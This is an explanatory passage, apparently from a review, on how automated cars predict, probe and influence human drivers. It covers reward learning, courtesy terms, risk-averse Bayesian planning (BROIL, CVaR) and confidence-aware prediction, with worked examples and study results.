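The researchers gave the car extra reward for having particular effects on the human driver and let the optimisation find the manoeuvres. When rewarded for slowing the human down, the car merged in front so that the human would brake. To move the human into a third lane, it blocked the other two lanes. At a four-way stop, where traffic from every direction must stop, it backed up slightly so that the human would go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres or any rule about signalling. The car also merged ahead of the human when its only goal was to reach its destination sooner.

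Sadigh then tested the planner on ten people, two women and eight men, each with at least two years' driving experience. They drove in the simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the comparison condition, the car had an ordinary reward for avoiding collisions and keeping up speed.

| Situation | Extra reward for | Human drivers' reaction | Statistical test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway, cars in separate lanes | Lower human speed | Drove more slowly | F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
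| Highway, car ahead of human | Human moving left, or right | Moved further to the intended side | F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Four-way stop | Human crossing first | Crossed first more often | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

High values of F and χ² mean that the difference between conditions was large compared with the variation within them. They do not measure how much speed the drivers lost. The drivers reacted in the intended direction, though not exactly as the model predicted.

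This is good evidence that the planner could influence people in the simulator, but ten people are a small sample and none of them was in danger. The comparison car had no reason to influence anyone, so the study doesn't measure how much time the method would save a car in traffic. The only evidence on that comes from simulation, where Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues found the car more efficient than one that treated the human as an obstacle. Sadigh considers the restriction to one human driver an even bigger limitation than the simple simulator, because it is unclear how to set up the problem when several drivers react to one another.

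### The driver model on German motorways

The planner depends on an accurate model of the driver, and the Berkeley group had learned that model in the same simulator they used for the tests. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, rebuilt the model and tried it on real traffic. They extracted 5,581 lane changes to the left from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and fitted separate weights to each one.

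The fitting failed for 2,302 of the lane changes. In nearly all of those, the procedure seemed to be moving toward weights that rewarded the driver for departing from their preferred speed. For the remaining 3,279, the researchers put a simulated driver with the learned weights back into the original situation and gave it perfect knowledge of where the surrounding vehicles would go. This should have been an easy test, since every human in the sample had changed lanes safely.

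| Simulated driver's behaviour | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Changed lanes, as the human had | 40.2% |
| Hit another vehicle | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane behind another vehicle | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

Even the simulated drivers that changed lanes left less room than the human drivers did. When they crossed the lane line, they were on average 0.85 seconds behind the vehicle in front, compared with 1.05 seconds for the humans.

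Siebinga and colleagues traced many of the collisions to the feature for closeness. A person who pulls out to overtake often moves into an area that this feature marks as too close to another vehicle. The fitting procedure can account for this only by setting a low penalty for closeness, as if the person hardly minded being near other vehicles. The simulated driver then has no reason to pull out, so it stays in its lane and runs into the vehicle ahead. More recordings would help little, because the fault is in the feature and the procedure can adjust only the weights. Siebinga and colleagues suggest replacing distance with time to collision, which is closer to how people judge risk.

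The test was also harsh because each set of weights came from a single lane change and the simulated drivers looked only a fifth of a second ahead, too short for them to gain anything by overtaking. The researchers tested the driver model on its own, not in a car that relied on it, so we don't know how often such a car would have made a dangerous decision. A car that overestimates other drivers' aggression will be too timid, and one that wrongly expects a driver to stay in lane may accelerate into their path.

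Sadigh's thesis describes a partial safeguard: a search for human actions that stay within a set distance of the learned model but still lead to a collision. Engineers can use it to find situations where safety depends on the model being almost exactly right. The search still requires a good estimate of how far real people depart from the model, and the motorway results suggest that this distance can be large.

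### Nudging to find out who is paying attention

A single set of weights cannot describe both a driver who will brake for a merging car and one who is looking at a phone. The planners described so far tell such drivers apart by watching them. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) instead had the car provoke a reaction that would show which kind of driver it faced. Researchers call this *active information gathering*, or probing.

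The car keeps a belief over possible types of driver and updates it by Bayes' rule after each human action. Its reward includes a term for becoming less uncertain:

reward = entropy(old belief) − entropy(new belief) + μ × ordinary driving reward

*Entropy* measures how spread out a belief is, and equals −Σ b log b, where b is the probability of each type. With logarithms to base 2, an even split between "attentive" and "distracted" has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90–10 split has about 0.47 bits. A manoeuvre expected to move the belief from an even split to a 90–10 split gains about 0.53 bits of information. The weight μ sets how much the car values ordinary driving, including avoiding collisions, relative to learning.

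Watching someone drive along an empty lane reveals little about whether they are paying attention, because attentive and distracted people drive alike there. The optimisation therefore favours actions to which they would respond differently. In simulation, the autonomous car edged into the human's lane, braked lightly in front of the human, or inched into a junction. The researchers modelled a distracted driver by manually lowering the ordinary learned model's weight on avoiding collisions.

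Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove against the car in those three situations. Each drove both attentively and while playing a game on a phone, and met both a probing car and a passive one that only watched. Averaged over both cars, the estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The probing car's estimates were significantly more accurate than the passive car's for both kinds of driver. In simulation, the passive car sometimes misjudged whether the driver was attentive.

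The car also acted on what it learned. It returned to its own lane if the driver was distracted, braked less sharply in front of a distracted driver, and stopped or even backed up at the junction. In another simulation, the car slowed and moved away slightly to find out whether a driver alongside wanted to merge. A driver who wanted the space began to take it and completed the merge sooner, although the car had no reward for helping.

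### When a probe is worth its risk

The merging example shows when probing makes sense. Suppose attentive drivers always brake, distracted ones never do, and a small nudge lowers the car's reward by 0.5 units but reveals which kind of driver it has met. If 10% of drivers are distracted, merging ahead without checking has an expected value of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 50 = −0.5. Merging behind is worth 1. Nudging first, then merging ahead of attentive drivers and behind distracted ones, is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 − 0.5 = 4.1. Nudging first is the best choice as long as the chance of distraction is between about 1% and 87.5%. Below that range, the car should merge ahead without checking, and above it, the car should merge behind.

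This assumes the nudge is harmless, but the distracted drivers it is meant to identify are the least likely to avoid the car. If a nudge led to a collision with one distracted driver in ten, its expected loss would double to 1 unit, and a planner that maximises expected value would still choose it. The Berkeley car had a similar problem. Sadigh reports that its ordinary driving reward was sometimes insufficient, and the car came dangerously close to the human, collided or left the road. Sadigh and colleagues also warn that a probe might turn a defensive driver into an aggressive one, and say they had not tested whether people would accept being probed.

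The original method leaves the balance between learning and driving to the fixed number μ, which the researchers chose by experiment. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, instead connect both probing and caution to the car's current uncertainty. They describe the human driver by a single hidden number, roughly how cooperative or aggressive the driver is, and define the car's *clarity* about it as

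clarity = 1 / (1 + variance of the estimate).

A penalty proportional to 1 − clarity encourages the planner to probe while it is unsure, and shrinks as it learns. The planner must also keep a safety margin equal to a fixed minimum plus an amount proportional to the variance. The margin applies to the conditional value at risk, here the average over the worst 5% of cases. If clarity rises from 0.5 to 0.84, the variance drops from 1 to about 0.19 and the extra margin shrinks by about four-fifths. The car moves gradually from testing the other driver to completing its manoeuvre, with no preset confidence threshold for switching.

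Wang and colleagues proved that the extra planning cost the car incurs to gain information is at most the weight on the clarity penalty multiplied by 1 − clarity, plus any error from solving the optimisation imperfectly. The proof assumes that the driver's character stays fixed during the encounter and that the predicted variance never increases.

In 500 simulated lane merges per method, their planner succeeded in 94.6% and collided in 1.2%, while their version of the Berkeley method succeeded in 86.6% and collided in 3.0%. Results were similar at junctions without signals, with success rates of 93.2% and 84.4%. Their planner's lead over the best competing method, D-MPPI, was much smaller. D-MPPI, which also learns about drivers as it goes, collided in seven merges (1.4%) compared with six for their planner, and finished about half a second sooner.

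Wang and colleagues also tested which parts of their method mattered by running an *ablation* study, which compares the full system with versions that lack one or more parts. The 2,880 runs varied the human's aggressiveness, the initial uncertainty and how well the car could see.

| Version | Success | Collisions | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores uncertainty | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.01 s |
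| Fixed safety margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.92 s |
| Probes, without the adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.21 s |
| Full method | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.63 s |

Probing without the adaptive margin led to four times as many collisions as a fixed margin, so the worry about its risk is justified. The adaptive margin removed more than half of those collisions. The fixed margin was still the safest version, but it took 2.3 seconds longer per manoeuvre than the full method. All the encounters involved one car and one simulated human, so the study does not show how a real driver would respond to the probes.

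### A driver who cannot read the car's plan

The Berkeley planner computes the human's best response to the car's whole plan, as if the driver could see it, but real drivers see only what the car has done so far. Sadigh replies that the plan covers such a short period that a person can guess the rest of it from the car's current motion. She accepts that the model would fail against an adversary but defends it as good enough for everyday driving. The user studies partly support her, because people reacted in the intended direction without being told the plan.

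The assumption that the driver knows the car's plan is harder to defend when the car is probing. A nudge is informative because the driver thinks the car may really be coming over. A driver who knew the car was ready to pull back would have less reason to brake. The model probably avoids this problem because the retreat usually falls beyond its short planning period. If so, it works because it leaves out whether the car will pull back, which is what the driver is trying to guess.

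The automated car and the human driver are guessing each other's goals at the same time, which is the starting point of *How Shall I Drive?* (2019). Suppose the car slows at a junction to see whether the driver wants to go first. The driver had meant to wait, but takes the slowing as an offer and goes. If the car's model predicts that only assertive drivers go in that situation, the car will conclude that the driver is assertive, when its own slowing caused the reaction. To interpret the driver's action correctly, the car has to estimate what the driver thinks the car is trying to do. The driver has the same problem in reverse, so the reasoning could continue through any number of levels.

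In Sadigh's general game, neither player knows the other's reward function. Her simplified version drops the driver's uncertainty about the car, and the probing method restores only the car's uncertainty about the driver. These simplifications make the calculation feasible, but they also make the car the leader in every encounter. That is dangerous if the human reasons the same way, because each will expect the other to brake and both will keep going.

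### Paying for the other driver's inconvenience

Even a planner that predicts people perfectly may treat them badly. In the merging example, the car gains 4 units by going ahead instead of behind, and the human pays 2 for braking. The car's calculation doesn't include those 2 units. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, a paper that Dragan of the original group co-wrote, argue that better predictions had made cars more aggressive, because a car that knows others will brake can cut in whenever this helps it. They propose adding a courtesy term to the car's cost:

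total cost = own cost + λ × max(0, human's cost with this plan − human's cost in a reference case)

λ sets how much weight the car gives to the other driver's interests. If the reference case is the human driver continuing undisturbed, merging ahead in the example is now worth 5 − 2λ, and the car goes behind once λ exceeds 2. The max(0, …) means the car is penalized for making the driver worse off but gets no reward for making them better off. This reflects the finding that people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. Sun and colleagues decided against adding the human's whole cost, since the car would then be penalized for inconvenience it had not caused and might become too conservative.

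They considered three reference cases: the car is absent, the car does whatever suits the human best, or the car carries on as before. For merging and for a left turn across oncoming traffic, all three lead to the same result. The results differ when a human wants to turn right into the path of an automated car coming from the left. If the reference is the car carrying on as before, the human would have had to slow down anyway, so the car can go first at no courtesy cost. With either of the other references, the car slows and lets the human turn. Choosing the reference therefore amounts to deciding who has priority, which is a question for traffic law as much as for engineering.

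In simulated merges, raising λ made the car leave a larger gap, until the human no longer had to brake. When the human was driving slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind. Sun and colleagues found that including courtesy in the reward function made predicted trajectories significantly closer to those of real drivers in the NGSIM recordings. A model that treats people as purely selfish will also mispredict them if they give up some progress for one another.

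A car with the courtesy term still has to infer the driver's goal, because it calculates inconvenience from its estimate of the human's cost function. An error in that estimate also distorts the calculation of courtesy. Asking the people affected is a more direct check. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) proposes judging a controller by how safe other drivers feel, how they rate the car's behaviour and how hard they have to work, as well as by whether merges succeed, with encounters between two human drivers as the baseline.

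Courtesy also causes delay. In Sun and colleagues' left-turn simulation, the selfish car turned at once and forced the oncoming human to brake, whereas the courteous car waited in the middle of the junction until the human had passed. The wait is short with one oncoming driver, but in a steady stream of traffic a high enough λ would make the car wait for everyone, much like the obstacle planner that the Berkeley group set out to improve.

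## Bayesian robust imitation learning, 2020: choosing how much risk to take

The Berkeley planner used the single set of weights for the human driver that made the recorded driving most probable, but many other sets usually fit the recordings about as well. Bayesian methods keep them all and assign each a probability. This leaves open how much the planner should guard against the reward functions under which its plan would turn out badly. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) made this adjustable in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. Their method, BROIL, optimises a mixture of the average result and the average of the worst results, in proportions set by a single number, λ.

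### Two explanations for a long gap

Suppose a driver on a single-lane road stays sixty metres behind a lorry. The driver may be in a hurry but afraid of a collision, or may have no reason to hurry. In a weighted-sum reward function, the first explanation means high weights on both speed and distance from other vehicles, and the second means a low weight on speed. Both explanations fit the driver's behaviour, so an hour of recordings from this road won't show which is right.

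Then the road widens to two lanes, with the ego vehicle coming up behind in the passing lane. The hurried driver will probably pull out to overtake, and the unhurried one will probably stay put. This kind of ambiguity is called *partial identifiability*. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that it does no harm while all the plausible reward functions lead to the same outcome, but here they lead to different outcomes just as the ego vehicle draws level.

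*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with infinite data. Demonstrations from different environments can help narrow the possibilities, and *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes earlier research that combined such demonstrations for this purpose.

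### Drivers who misjudge risk

A third possible explanation for the long gap is that the driver overestimates how often lorries brake. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, found a similar driver among ten people in a driving simulator. The participants had to follow an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the car did nothing, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. The participants knew the four manoeuvres but had to learn the probabilities from experience.

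One participant stayed about six car lengths back. According to the fitted risk-sensitive model, this driver treated the 0.3 chance of braking as if it were between 0.5 and 0.85. The model predicted the participant's following distance about 22% more accurately than a model that used the true probabilities. For another participant, who followed at about three car lengths, the two models did equally well. Singh and colleagues had only a minute of training data per person, and the risk-sensitive model sometimes predicted braking too early when the cars were far apart. It did better when the cars were close and a collision was a real possibility.

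People also misjudge risk in ways that the noisily rational model cannot reproduce. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) considered an automated car waiting to turn left while a human driver approaches a yellow light. They asked 30 people online whether, as the driver, they would accelerate or stop. Running a red light would bring a $500 ticket, and stopping would bring a fine for returning a rental car late. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and accelerating had the better expected result.

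Even with β set to zero, a noisily rational model makes the two choices equally likely, so it can never predict that most people will pick the worse one. Kwon and colleagues instead used *cumulative prospect theory*, a model from behavioural economics in which people exaggerate small probabilities and may feel losses more strongly than gains. It predicted the answers much better than the noisily rational model at the 5% risk, and about as well at 95%, where stopping was the sensible choice. The people were answering a survey rather than driving, and the researchers tested the more dangerous case, drivers who rashly run the light, only on simulated answers.

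Allowing for such errors makes the ambiguity worse because it adds possible explanations, but knowing which error a driver makes can reduce it. In a simulated merge in *Human irrationality*, drivers who planned far enough ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferred speed, so their driving revealed almost nothing about that preference. Short-sighted drivers who strongly preferred speed went off the road to overtake. A planner that correctly modeled them as short-sighted gained about half of the information it lacked. If it incorrectly modeled them as noisily rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their driving.

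### A distribution over reward functions

*Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* applies Bayes' rule to whole reward functions:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

Here P(R) is the probability of reward function R before any driving has been observed, D is the set of demonstrations, and P(D | R) is the probability that a person with reward function R would have driven that way. The usual method computes P(D | R) by multiplying the noisily rational probabilities of all the recorded actions:

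P(D | R) = ∏ exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The product covers every recorded pair of situation s and action a, and the sum covers every action a′ that the person could have taken in that situation. Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on.

Suppose the driver behind the lorry is equally likely to be hurried or unhurried, and either kind of driver would hang back on the single-lane road with probability 0.9. Ten observations there leave the belief at 50–50. When the second lane opens, suppose a hurried driver would stay behind the lorry with probability 0.2 and an unhurried one with probability 0.9. If the driver stays, the belief in "unhurried" rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. Before the road widened, a method that returns one reward function would have returned one of the two explanations with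 no evidence favouring it over the other.

With several continuous weights there are too many reward functions to list. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) credits the first solution to Ramachandran and Amir, who in 2007 drew samples with a *Markov chain Monte Carlo* method. The computer takes random steps through the possible weights, spending more time near those that explain the demonstrations well, and the points it visits approximate the distribution. This is slow because the computer must repeatedly work out the best behaviour for new reward functions.

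### Mixing the average with the tail

Once it has a distribution, a planner can optimise average performance over it, or performance under the worst reward function consistent with the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues argue that neither suits every task. A car that detects a strange object on the road should treat it as a hazard, whereas a vacuuming robot that meets a strange pattern on the carpet can carry on. But even a car can be too cautious, so they propose choosing the plan that maximises

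λ × E[ψ] + (1 − λ) × CVaR[ψ]

where ψ is the plan's performance under a reward function drawn from the distribution. The first term is the average over all the reward functions. The second is the conditional value at risk, the average over the worst 5%, say. At λ = 1 only the average counts, and at λ = 0 only the tail does.

Suppose a plan scores 0 under 90% of the reward functions and −20 under the other 10%, and the tail is the worst 30%. The tail then contains all of the bad 10% and a further 20% that score 0, so the CVaR is 0.1 × (−20) / 0.3 ≈ −6.7. An older measure, *value at risk*, records only the score at which the tail begins. That score is 0 here, so the measure misses the −20 completely. The general formula, for a tail that makes up a fraction t of the distribution, is

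CVaR[ψ] = the maximum over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − ψ)] / t }

In the example, the maximum is at σ = 0, which gives the same −6.7. Written this way, the whole BROIL objective becomes a linear program if the problem has a finite number of situations and known consequences. A linear program is a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Brown and colleagues could solve problems with thousands of situations in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

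Computing CVaR also amounts to exaggerating the probability of the worst outcomes, by a factor of up to 1/t, and then taking the average. The cautious participant in Singh's simulator treated a 0.3 chance as up to 0.85. If the worst outcome is the car ahead braking, this is much like considering only the worst 35% of outcomes. BROIL's caution comes from uncertainty about the reward function rather than from the demonstrator's attitude to risk, so its plan can be safer than the demonstrations.

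### Two small experiments

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL without demonstrations, on a factory machine that ages in four stages. At each stage the planner could replace parts, at a fairly predictable cost, or do nothing, which was cheap on average but had a growing chance of being very expensive. They drew 2,000 reward functions and used the worst 1% as the tail. At λ = 1 the planner never replaced anything. At λ = 0 it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third stages and always did in the fourth. Values in between made average performance slightly worse but greatly improved performance in the tail.

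The second experiment used a grid of red and white cells with unknown penalties and a single demonstration, which avoided red on its way to the exit. The demonstration didn't show what to do near the top right, where the shortest route to the exit crosses red. At λ = 1 the planner took that route. At λ = 0, the most cautious setting, its route depended on how the researchers measured performance. When they measured it relative to the demonstrator, the planner avoided red entirely, because the demonstrator had never entered red and so would not share the loss if red carried a high penalty. When they measured the plan's own total reward, the planner still crossed one red cell, because white cells might carry a high penalty too and a short route passes through fewer of them.

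BROIL did better than a worst-case method and a risk-neutral one. Both of those methods tried to match how often the demonstrator visited each colour, which sometimes made them wander. But the researchers scored every method against the distribution of reward functions that BROIL had optimised for, so the comparison shows that the optimisation works but doesn't test whether the distribution was any good.

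### Larger tasks

Linear programming needs a finite list of situations, which a moving car doesn't have. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replaced linear programming with repeated trial runs. After each batch of runs, their algorithm scores the behaviour under every sampled reward function, finds those in the tail, and adjusts the behaviour with extra weight on them. With λ = 0.5 and the worst 5% as the tail, a reward function in the tail counts 21 times as much as an equally probable one outside it.

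They compared this with a method that inferred the same kind of distribution but optimised only the average reward. Both methods learned from a few pairs of demonstrations ranked by people or researchers.

| Task | λ | Mixed objective | Average reward only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting rubbish | 0.8 | 8.4 pieces; 0.1 steps in the forbidden area | 1.6 pieces; 1.2 steps |
| Reaching a target with a robot arm | 0.15 | 102.0 steps on target; 1.7 in an unfamiliar area | 94.5 steps; 13.5 |
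| Atari boxing game | 0.3 | Score of 23.9 | Score of 1.6 |

Caution led the rubbish-collecting robot to do its job. So much of the demonstrations took place in the permitted area that the average reward function gave about as much reward for being there as for picking up rubbish. Some of the sampled reward functions gave no reward for being there, so a planner that also had to do acceptably under those collected rubbish. The results are less useful for choosing λ. Its value differed in every task, and for the rubbish and boxing tasks the researchers reported the best value they had found. In a separate navigation task, λ = 0 did worse than λ = 0.2 on both average and tail performance because training became unstable.

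Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, studied terrain that was missing from the demonstrations. A person drove a simulated ground robot along asphalt in an area without mud, and the robot then had to cross areas with mud. An ordinary method left the weight for mud at its starting value of zero, which ranked mud above grass, because nothing in the data changed it. In one test, 90% of the route this method chose was in mud, while the Bayesian version found a path of similar length with none. In another, avoiding mud lengthened the route from 267 to 436 units.

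Ellis and colleagues used a rule based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, rather than CVaR. The rule gives a terrain the lowest allowed weight when the uncertainty about it reaches 99% of the maximum. Going by their figures, the rule never applied, since the uncertainty about mud was at most 98.1%. The robot avoided mud because the allowed weights ran from −2 to 1, so a terrain about which it knew almost nothing got a negative weight on average. The researchers' choice of range had made the robot cautious before it saw any data. With a threshold of 95%, the rule would have given both grass and mud the lowest weight in one version, and the robot would have had no reason to prefer grass.

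The most recent of these methods, by Bajgar and colleagues, speeds up inference by learning a distribution over Q values directly and then calculating the rewards from them. They tested it on 100 random grids with five short demonstrations each, and used a slow but accurate sampler as a reference. A score of 0 means random behaviour and 100 means the best possible.

| Inference and objective | Average over the distribution | Worst 10% | True reward |
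| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate sampler, average | 112.1 | 59.9 | 75.4 |
| Accurate sampler, CVaR | 107.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 |
| Fast method, average | 106.4 | 49.0 | 70.8 |
| Fast method, CVaR | 89.6 | 49.7 | 66.9 |

With accurate inference, optimising for the tail raised the worst-10% score by 2.2 points and lowered the average by 4.4. With the fast method, it lowered the average by almost 17 points and raised the worst-10% score by less than one, well within the margin of error. An approximation can be accurate in the middle of a distribution but poor in the tail, which is the part used to calculate CVaR. Bajgar and colleagues also tested the fast method in a simple highway simulator, where it matched the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrations, but they compared average and cautious planning only on the grids.

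More data reduces this caution when the uncertainty is about how the world responds to actions. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the pessimism CVaR adds in this case shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as much data halves it. But uncertainty about rewards may not shrink with more data. If two reward functions explain the behaviour of the driver behind the lorry equally well, a thousand more hours of data from the single-lane road leave both in the distribution, and the planner stays as cautious as before.

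### The left turn, with a setting for caution

BROIL is designed for a robot that is meant to serve the reward function it is unsure about. The rubbish-collecting robot does not know exactly what its owner wants, so it hedges between the possibilities. An ego vehicle, however, is not trying to maximise an oncoming driver's reward. If it applied BROIL to that reward unchanged, it would look for a plan that suited the driver under most interpretations of what the driver wanted, which would not directly protect anyone from a crash.

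For other road users, the distribution over reward functions belongs in the prediction. The ego vehicle works out what the driver would do under each reward function and what its own plan would then cost, and applies the risk measure to its own cost. In the left-turn example, with a 0.7 chance that the oncoming driver yields and the worst 30% of cases as the tail, the costs are:

| Action | Expected cost | Average of the worst 30% | Mixed cost |
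| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go | 30 | 100 | 100 − 70λ |
| Wait | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Creep forward | 3.2 | 6 | 6 − 2.8λ |

Creeping beats waiting when 6 − 2.8λ is less than 5, which requires λ to exceed about 0.36. Going is never the best choice. If the oncoming car then slows slightly and the belief in yielding rises to 0.90, the worst 30% for creeping consists of about 10% of cases at a cost of 6 and 20% at a cost of 2, averaging 3.3, so creeping now beats waiting at every value of λ. Even at λ = 0, then, this planner uses evidence that a worst-case planner ignores.

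The tail has to consist of outcomes, but BROIL averages over chance events within each reward function before it looks for the worst reward functions. Suppose the ego vehicle assigns probability 1 to the driver meaning to yield, but 2% of such drivers fail to notice the ego vehicle. Under BROIL's averaging, going costs 2 units, less than waiting, and the possible cost of 100 never appears in the tail. If the planner instead averages the worst 5% of outcomes, the tail cost of going is 40, and going beats waiting only if λ is above 0.92.

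### Who sets λ

Brown and colleagues let the user choose λ according to their tolerance for risk. That is reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, because its owner bears the consequences of too much or too little caution. When an automated car turns left, its passengers save time, but the people in the oncoming car share the danger and have no say in λ. A company that chose λ from its customers' preferences alone would probably set it too high.

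It would also be hard for a regulator to prescribe a value for λ, because cars with the same λ can differ in how cautiously they drive, depending on the costs and the size of the tail. If the cost of a conflict while creeping were 10 units instead of 6, the threshold in the left turn would rise from 0.36 to 0.89. If the tail were the worst half of cases instead of the worst 30%, creeping would be the better choice at every λ.

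A developer can avoid part of this problem by running the planner at many values of λ and plotting average performance against tail performance, as Brown and colleagues did for the ageing machine. People can then debate delays and dangerous encounters, which they understand, instead of λ. But the curve is calculated from the planner's own distribution. Javed and colleagues could pick the best λ afterwards because they knew the true reward in their games, but nobody knows an oncoming driver's true reward function.

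### Reward functions missing from the distribution

CVaR protects against reward functions that the distribution treats as unlikely, but not against ones it leaves out. Suppose a driver slows for a speed bump and means to keep going, and the ego vehicle's model allows only for drivers who yield and drivers who don't. In that model, each slight slowing multiplies the estimated odds of yielding by four. After five, the estimated chance that the driver will keep going is about 0.04%, and going has a tail cost of 0.8 even if the tail is the worst 5% of outcomes. Even at the most cautious setting, λ = 0, the car now goes. But every driver slows for a bump, so the slowing was no evidence of yielding, and the true chance of a conflict is still 30%.

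The outcome changes if the speed bump is on the list, even at a low probability. Suppose 1 of the original 30 percentage points for keeping going belongs to drivers who slow for some other reason, and that they slow as readily as those who yield. After five slowings, the estimated chance of a conflict is about 1.4%. A planner that minimises expected cost still goes, because going has an expected cost of 1.4 and creeping 2.1. With the worst 5% as the tail, the tail cost of going is 29, and a planner that also weighs tail cost keeps creeping unless λ is above roughly 0.98. CVaR is valuable here because it lets a small, roughly guessed probability change the planner's decision.

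Errors in the model of human choice can do similar damage, because they distort the probability of every reward function at once. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the human model can produce a large error in the inferred reward. It also gives conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model, and in its experiments better human models consistently led to better inferences. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how far real behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inference fails. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), they found that the assumption of perfect rationality tolerates no error, while noisy rationality tolerates a fair range.

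Brown and colleagues say that BROIL does not guarantee safety. A planner could add a broad "none of the above" option to its list of explanations for the driver's behaviour, or it could become more cautious when the behaviour no longer fits any explanation on the list.

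## Confidence-aware prediction, 2018 to 2026: noticing when the model of a person is wrong

A planner that applies Bayes' rule only to goals will become confident in the best-fitting goal on its list, even when none of them explains the person's movement well. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) had the robot also keep a belief over the rationality coefficient β. They treat β as a measure of how well the model currently describes a particular person, and call it *model confidence*. While the person acts as predicted, high values of β gain probability and the predictions stay narrow. When the person does something that was unlikely under the model, low values gain probability, the predictions spread out, and the robot stays farther away.

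A person can be acting rationally even when β is low. Someone who walks around a puddle that the robot hasn't detected is behaving sensibly, but the detour looks random under a model that accounts only for the destination. The robot can respond well without discovering the puddle, as long as it detects that its predictions have stopped working.

### Updating the belief over β

The update is Bayes' rule again, this time applied to β:

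new belief(β) ∝ old belief(β) × P(action | goal, β)

Suppose a pedestrian is heading for a known doorway. At each step they can go straight or step to the left or right, and a sideways step is 1 unit worse for reaching the doorway. The robot considers two values of β, 3 (the model fits) and 0 (the model is useless). The noisily rational formula gives a person with β = 3 a probability of 0.91 of going straight and 0.045 of taking each sideways step. With β = 0, all three moves have probability 1/3.

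The robot starts with even odds and sees the person take two steps straight ahead, then two to the left. The last column gives the chance that their next three steps will all be to the left.

| Observed step | Belief in β = 3 | Chance of three left steps next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 50% | 1.9% |
| Straight | 73% | 1.0% |
| Straight | 88% | 0.4% |
| Left | 50% | 1.8% |
| Left | 12% | 3.3% |

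Fisac and colleagues' planner rejects any point on a path where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%. A robot using this rule could pass through a spot three steps to the person's left after the two straight steps, but not after a single sideways step.

One sideways step cancels almost exactly two straight ones here, so after ten straight steps the belief would take five sideways steps to return to even, which is far too slow. Fisac and colleagues therefore move the belief part of the way back to equal probabilities between observations, so that older evidence counts for less. If the robot mixes in a tenth of its starting belief before each update, its confidence never rises above 97%, and two sideways steps lower it to 17% however long the person has walked straight.

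Fisac and colleagues used about ten values of β in their system. They also describe a joint belief over β and the person's goal, so that a change of destination need not look like a failure of the model if the new destination is one of the goals the system considers.

A belief over β would have helped with only one of the two misspecified models discussed earlier, because it can detect behaviour that fits none of the listed goals but not behaviour that fits the wrong one. Uber's software in Tempe had no goal for crossing away from a crosswalk. Walking sideways across a traffic lane is very improbable for an object classified as a vehicle following its lane, so confidence in that prediction would have fallen, provided that the software kept the pedestrian's tracking history. The driver who slows for a speed bump is harder to catch. The model predicts that a driver who means to yield will slow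 down, so each touch of the brake raises confidence in the wrong explanation.

### A drone and a coffee spill

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. They compared the adaptive belief with two fixed settings. Setting β = 0.05 makes the predictions very wide, while β = 10 keeps them narrow whatever the person does. They measured how close the quadcopter came to the person and how long it took to reach its destination.

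In the first situation, people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, and all three versions did about equally well. In the second, people had to walk around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map. The adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than both fixed versions, which came closer to the person. In the third, people walked to two known goals and then to one the drone did not know about. The three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster than the others. Keeping confidence permanently low therefore brought no benefit in any of the three situations.

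The recorded walkers could not react to a simulated drone, so the test matched the planner's assumption that people ignore the robot. Fisac and colleagues also flew a small real drone around a person, but as a demonstration rather than a measured comparison. Their 1% limit is somewhat optimistic because the planner checks each moment of a path separately, and the risk of collision can add up over the whole path. The planner relies on frequent replanning to catch a growing risk.

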